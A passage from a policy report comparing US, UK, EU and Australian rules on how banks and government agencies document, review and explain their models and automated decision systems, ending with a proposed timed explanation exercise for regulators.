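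| UK principles on banks' models | Models at banks that calculate their capital with their own models | Documents that would let an outside expert replicate the results | Independent reviewers inside the bank, then supervisors | Supervisors can demand repairs or order an outside review at the bank's expense |
| UK conduct rules | Any system that a regulated firm uses | Evidence that the firm's controls work in practice | The firm's senior managers | Fines for the firm, and action against the managers responsible |
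| EU AI Act | AI for listed uses such as credit and public benefits | Technical documents, automatic logs, trained overseers, an explanation on request | Usually the supplier, which assesses its own product | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for many breaches |
| Australian privacy law | Programs that use personal information in significant decisions | A general description in the privacy policy | Nobody has to | The information commissioner can investigate |

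Under most of these rules, the organization or its supplier does the checking before anyone is harmed. Regulators can usually inspect before then too, but few rules require them to.

### How US guidance on models changed in 2026

From 2011, US banks built and reviewed their models under a guidance letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes the new guidance as shorter and less specific about how banks should carry out their responsibilities.

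| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions | "Adequate", with no stated reader or level of detail |
| Independent review | Generally by people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | By objective experts with "sufficient independence", with less emphasis on reporting lines |
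| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Checking the computer code | Discussed in detail | No detailed discussion |

The old documentation standard came close to a test of whether a bank understood its own models. An examiner could give the documents to a bank employee who did not know the model and ask her to explain how it worked. SR 26-2 gives examiners no comparable standard. It does mention that documents help operations continue, presumably even after a model's developer leaves.

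The change to independent review is easier to defend. According to SR 26-2, the quality of a review depends on its rigor, not on where the reviewers sit in the organization. A separate department that knows little about a model can produce a useless review, and European supervisors found that some banks' audit departments lacked the necessary skills. But a reviewer who reports to the developer's manager has a reason not to find fault. SR 11-7 addressed this by discussing reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, reviewers should still have enough standing to get a model changed, but the bank decides how to give it to them.

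SR 26-2 recommends that banks understand the design, underlying data and performance of models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Houston's school district had no comparable understanding of its teacher ratings.

The agencies attributed the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. Orrick adds that banks, especially small ones, had been applying the old guidance more rigidly than the regulators intended. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change to the national banks it supervises in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

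SR 26-2 states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. The agencies had already adopted a rule in 2021 that examiners should not criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore needs grounds beyond thin documentation to object, such as a lender's refusal notices giving wrong reasons because its staff know too little about the model.

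The explicit statement could still affect what banks do, because Orrick reports that the old guidance drove substantial spending on documentation and regular reviews. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. She cited the growing risks from AI, but the policies also limit what an examiner can do about an old model that nobody understands.

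### Why a rules engine is not a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and also software that follows fixed rules, unless one of these theories underlies that software's design or use.

The Australian rule that cancelled a job seeker's payment after a third failure without a reasonable excuse does not meet any part of the definition. Counting to three is not complex. The threshold came from the policy, not from statistical, economic or financial theory. The output was a cancelled payment, not an estimate.

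None of the organizations in the next table was a bank subject to SR 26-2. The last column shows how a bank would probably classify a system that worked the same way.

| System | How it reached a result | A model under SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's router | Sent orders until a count reached a target | No |
| Robodebt | Spread a yearly income evenly over the fortnights | No, because it was simple arithmetic |
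| Job-seeker penalties | Counted failures and days | No |
| Arkansas home care | Sorted people into tiers by their answers | Only if statistical research underlies the tiers |
| Equifax's scores | Fed attributes from credit files into scoring models | Yes for the scores, less clearly for the code that calculated the dates |
| Houston teacher ratings | Compared students' progress with a statistical average | Yes |
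| Dutch reoffending scores | Added up weights estimated from past cases | Yes |

Robodebt is the least obvious of these. Averaging estimates income by assuming that people earn about the same every fortnight, so a statistician might call it a poor model. But the definition requires complexity, and dividing annual income by 26 is not complex.

SR 11-7 probably would not have covered the job-seeker rule either, because it also defined models as producing quantitative estimates. But its definition included methods based on mathematical theories and did not explicitly exclude fixed rules, so a cautious bank had some reason to put such software on its list of models. Orrick expects banks may now remove simple rule-based systems and spreadsheets from those lists.

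There is a good case for SR 26-2's exclusion of fixed rules. Much of model risk management is comparing estimates with what later happened, which makes no sense for a rule that estimates nothing. A large bank has so many fixed rules that reviewing each one as a model would leave less time for the models that could ruin the bank. Banks also have other controls on software, and under SR 26-2 each bank decides through its own governance what controls the excluded tools need.

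This defence works for statistical testing but not for documentation. A bank needs to know who owns a rule, what authorizes it and what else depends on it, whether or not the rule rests on a theory. Regulators could exempt rule-based systems from statistical testing and still expect documentation for any rule that can freeze an account or refuse a loan.

### What US examiners can ask about AI

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because they considered these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, but no such request seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than seven months later.

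PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had already begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners already have some tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

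On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. The OCC tells examiners to consider how much harm a system could do and how much authority it has, not how sophisticated it is. For example, "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could present greater ..." than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026).

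For a system like Knight's router, that is a much better test than asking whether the system rests on a statistical theory. But the framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. An old rules engine that nobody thinks of as AI could fall outside both documents, even though the OCC's own example shows why such an engine can be dangerous.

The OCC's supervisory framework covers much of what an examiner would want to know. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is for, who can start it, which data it can use and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may also keep a list linking each system to an owner. A system's risk rating depends partly on whether anyone can explain it.

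According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and does not require them to assess themselves against it. An examiner can therefore ask who understands a system, but a poor answer would not breach the framework. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from federal agencies, which have excluded AI agents from their guidance.

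### What UK supervisors expect

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has had its own principles for managing models since May 2024. They cover how a bank identifies and ranks its models, who is responsible for them, how it develops and uses them, how independent staff validate them, and what it does about their weaknesses. They apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so they don't cover many smaller banks.

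The PRA kept the kind of documentation standard that the US agencies dropped. A bank's documents should be detailed enough for an independent expert to understand how a model operates, identify its main assumptions and replicate its results. A supervisor can test this by giving the documents to such an expert. The bank must also make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework and assess itself against the PRA's principles at least once a year.

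The PRA also treated rule-based systems differently. If a set of decision rules is complex and has a material effect on business decisions, a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to it, even if the rules are not a model. Doing so would bring some rules engines under review, but a bank is only expected to consider it. The job-seeker rules might still fall outside this provision because each was simple on its own, although their combined effect was hard to predict.

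In 2022 the PRA and the FCA asked whether firms needed more than the existing rules for AI. The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarizes the replies, reports that respondents thought existing governance structures were sufficient, but that regulators could strengthen or clarify parts of the approach to model risk. These replies are weak evidence that existing rules are enough, because firms have an interest in saying so.

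The FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers, does not plan to write rules specifically for AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, firms should be able to produce evidence of how their AI governance works in practice. The FCA relies mainly on two existing sets of rules. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a business, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both will stay as they are after a review of AI that the FCA commissioned, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

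Firms struggled to apply these general duties to new technology, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's programmes for testing AI. LawFuel reports that the examples concern the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep operating when systems fail. LawFuel advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and prepare evidence for supervisors.

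Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Other lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. Both views could be right, since a firm could face enforcement without having had a clear standard to meet. Examples show a firm what to avoid if its own system resembles one of them, but not how many decisions its staff should be able to explain.

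In late November the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI agents and is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The US agencies had excluded such agents from their model guidance seven months earlier.

### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than the UK or US approach to legally requiring organizations to understand their own automated decisions. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, decides whether they qualify for public benefits, or estimates their risk of reoffending.

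| Duty | What it requires | Which ability it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The system logs events automatically, and both supplier and user generally keep the logs for at least six months | Reconstruct |
| Human oversight | The user assigns trained people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Mainly predict |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A person can ask for a clear account of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Reconstruct, and partly justify |

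Article 86 gives this right to anyone whom a decision affects legally or in a similarly significant way, if that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision has to answer, so a bank or agency cannot simply refer the person to its software vendor. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Someone refused a loan may therefore rely on data protection law, under the EU court's judgment in the Austrian phone case.

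Six months of logs may not be enough, since Houston's teachers sued after about three years and one error in the Australian penalty system lasted almost six years. Logs also record what happened but not why anyone thought the rule behind it was lawful.

The Act has a gap similar to the one in SR 26-2. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch reoffending formula, whose weights came from past cases, might count as AI (the probation service and its inspectors disagreed). The software that cancelled Australian job seekers' payments almost certainly would not. EU data protection law partly fills this gap, because its rules on automated decisions apply whatever technique the software uses.

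The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. The law as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties and Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and benefits. If the EU adopted that change before August 2026, those duties do not yet apply in December 2026; otherwise, they do. The proposal did not change Article 86's own date, but the right covers only systems that count as high-risk under the postponed part of the Act, so a delay would probably leave it with nothing to apply to. An applicant relying on Article 86 should first check the dates currently set in the Act.

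The Act as adopted exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before the duties apply, unless someone significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption spares organizations an expensive review of everything they own, but it covers the systems whose builders are most likely to have left. It also gives organizations a reason not to redesign systems they no longer understand.

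### What Australia has changed since Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia set up a new body, or expand an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine the technical aspects of these processes and their effect on "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Commission also wanted a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would tell people when automation affects them, explain the process in plain language, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

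The audit remit does not mention lawfulness, although the Commission said elsewhere that automation must be lawful to be trustworthy. The omission is surprising after Robodebt, because an auditor who examined only the scheme's technical aspects would have found software that averaged incomes as its designers intended. Publishing the business rules would have helped more, because a welfare lawyer could have compared the averaging rule with the Social Security Act without relying on the departments' legal advice.

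The government accepted the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions in late 2024. The reforms to the tribunal and the Ombudsman's powers described earlier cover what happens after a complaint or during an investigation. Neither creates a body that routinely audits automated decisions before anyone complains.

The most concrete new duty comes from amendments to the Privacy Act that became law on 10 December 2024. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and the businesses that the Act covers must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the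 kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved.

Unlike SR 26-2 and the AI Act, this law covers simple rules. An agency that cancels payments by counting missed appointments will have to disclose this. The agency has to find out which of its decisions are automated before it can write an accurate policy.

An agency needs very little understanding of its own system to make the disclosure. Its policy could say that the agency "uses attendance records to make automated decisions about payments" and satisfy much of the duty. The agency could write that sentence without knowing whether its rule still matched the Social Security law. A job seeker could not learn from it which appointment counted against her, or whether an official had considered her circumstances, and the disclosure law gives her no new right to an explanation of her own case.

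### What regulators could add with their existing powers

Regulators could find out more about what organizations understand without new laws. US bank examiners can already inspect records and question staff. UK financial regulators can demand information and order a report by an outside expert. The Australian Ombudsman can compel officials to answer questions and produce documents. All of them can ask how an organization reached a decision without first defining "AI" or "model".

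A regulator can run a timed explanation exercise, a short version of the audit tests described earlier. It chooses a system based on the harm it could do and asks staff to explain 20 recent decisions drawn at random, with the same half-day limit for each. It records who answered and whether they needed the vendor's help.

Twenty cases would be enough to detect a serious problem but not to certify a system. If staff cannot explain 10 percent of decisions, the chance that at least one such decision appears among the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If they cannot explain 2 percent, the chance is only about 33 percent. The regulator therefore also needs a few cases from rare paths and recently changed code, as a full audit does.

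The workload would be moderate. At seven hours per case, the earlier estimate for an audit, 20 cases would take 140 hours. At 50 organizations, that comes to 7,000 hours, about a year's work for four people, not counting preparation and travel. Large banks could easily handle their share, but a small lender or local council might not, so the regulator could give it five cases and come back only if the answers were poor.

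Firms could reasonably object that the exercise would duplicate some of the validation, audits and legal reviews they already pay for. The regulator could reduce the duplication by accepting a recent internal test if the firm had chosen the cases at random and kept the failures in the results. Firms might also argue that good outcomes matter more than explanations, but that argument gets weaker the more harm an error can do.

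Legal risk is harder to deal with, because a bank that records that it cannot explain a loan refusal creates evidence that a customer's lawyer could use against it. US examination findings are generally confidential, which would make banks more willing to take part but would also keep customers from learning about the failure. Vendors will object to revealing trade secrets, but they can explain a decision to a regulator in private.

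US banks could also object that the exercise would in effect make voluntary guidance mandatory. Examiners could avoid this by treating a poor result as a reason to look further and reserving formal action for cases in which a law already requires an explanation, such as a refused loan. But they could then do less about an unexplained rule that broke no specific law.

Regulators would need skilled staff of their own, because examiners must understand an explanation to tell whether it is wrong. They could begin with ten volunteer organizations, examine a few systems at each, including some with no apparent problems, and publish the combined results without names. Even a small trial would provide some of the first evidence on how often organizations cannot explain their automated decisions and how much it costs to find out.
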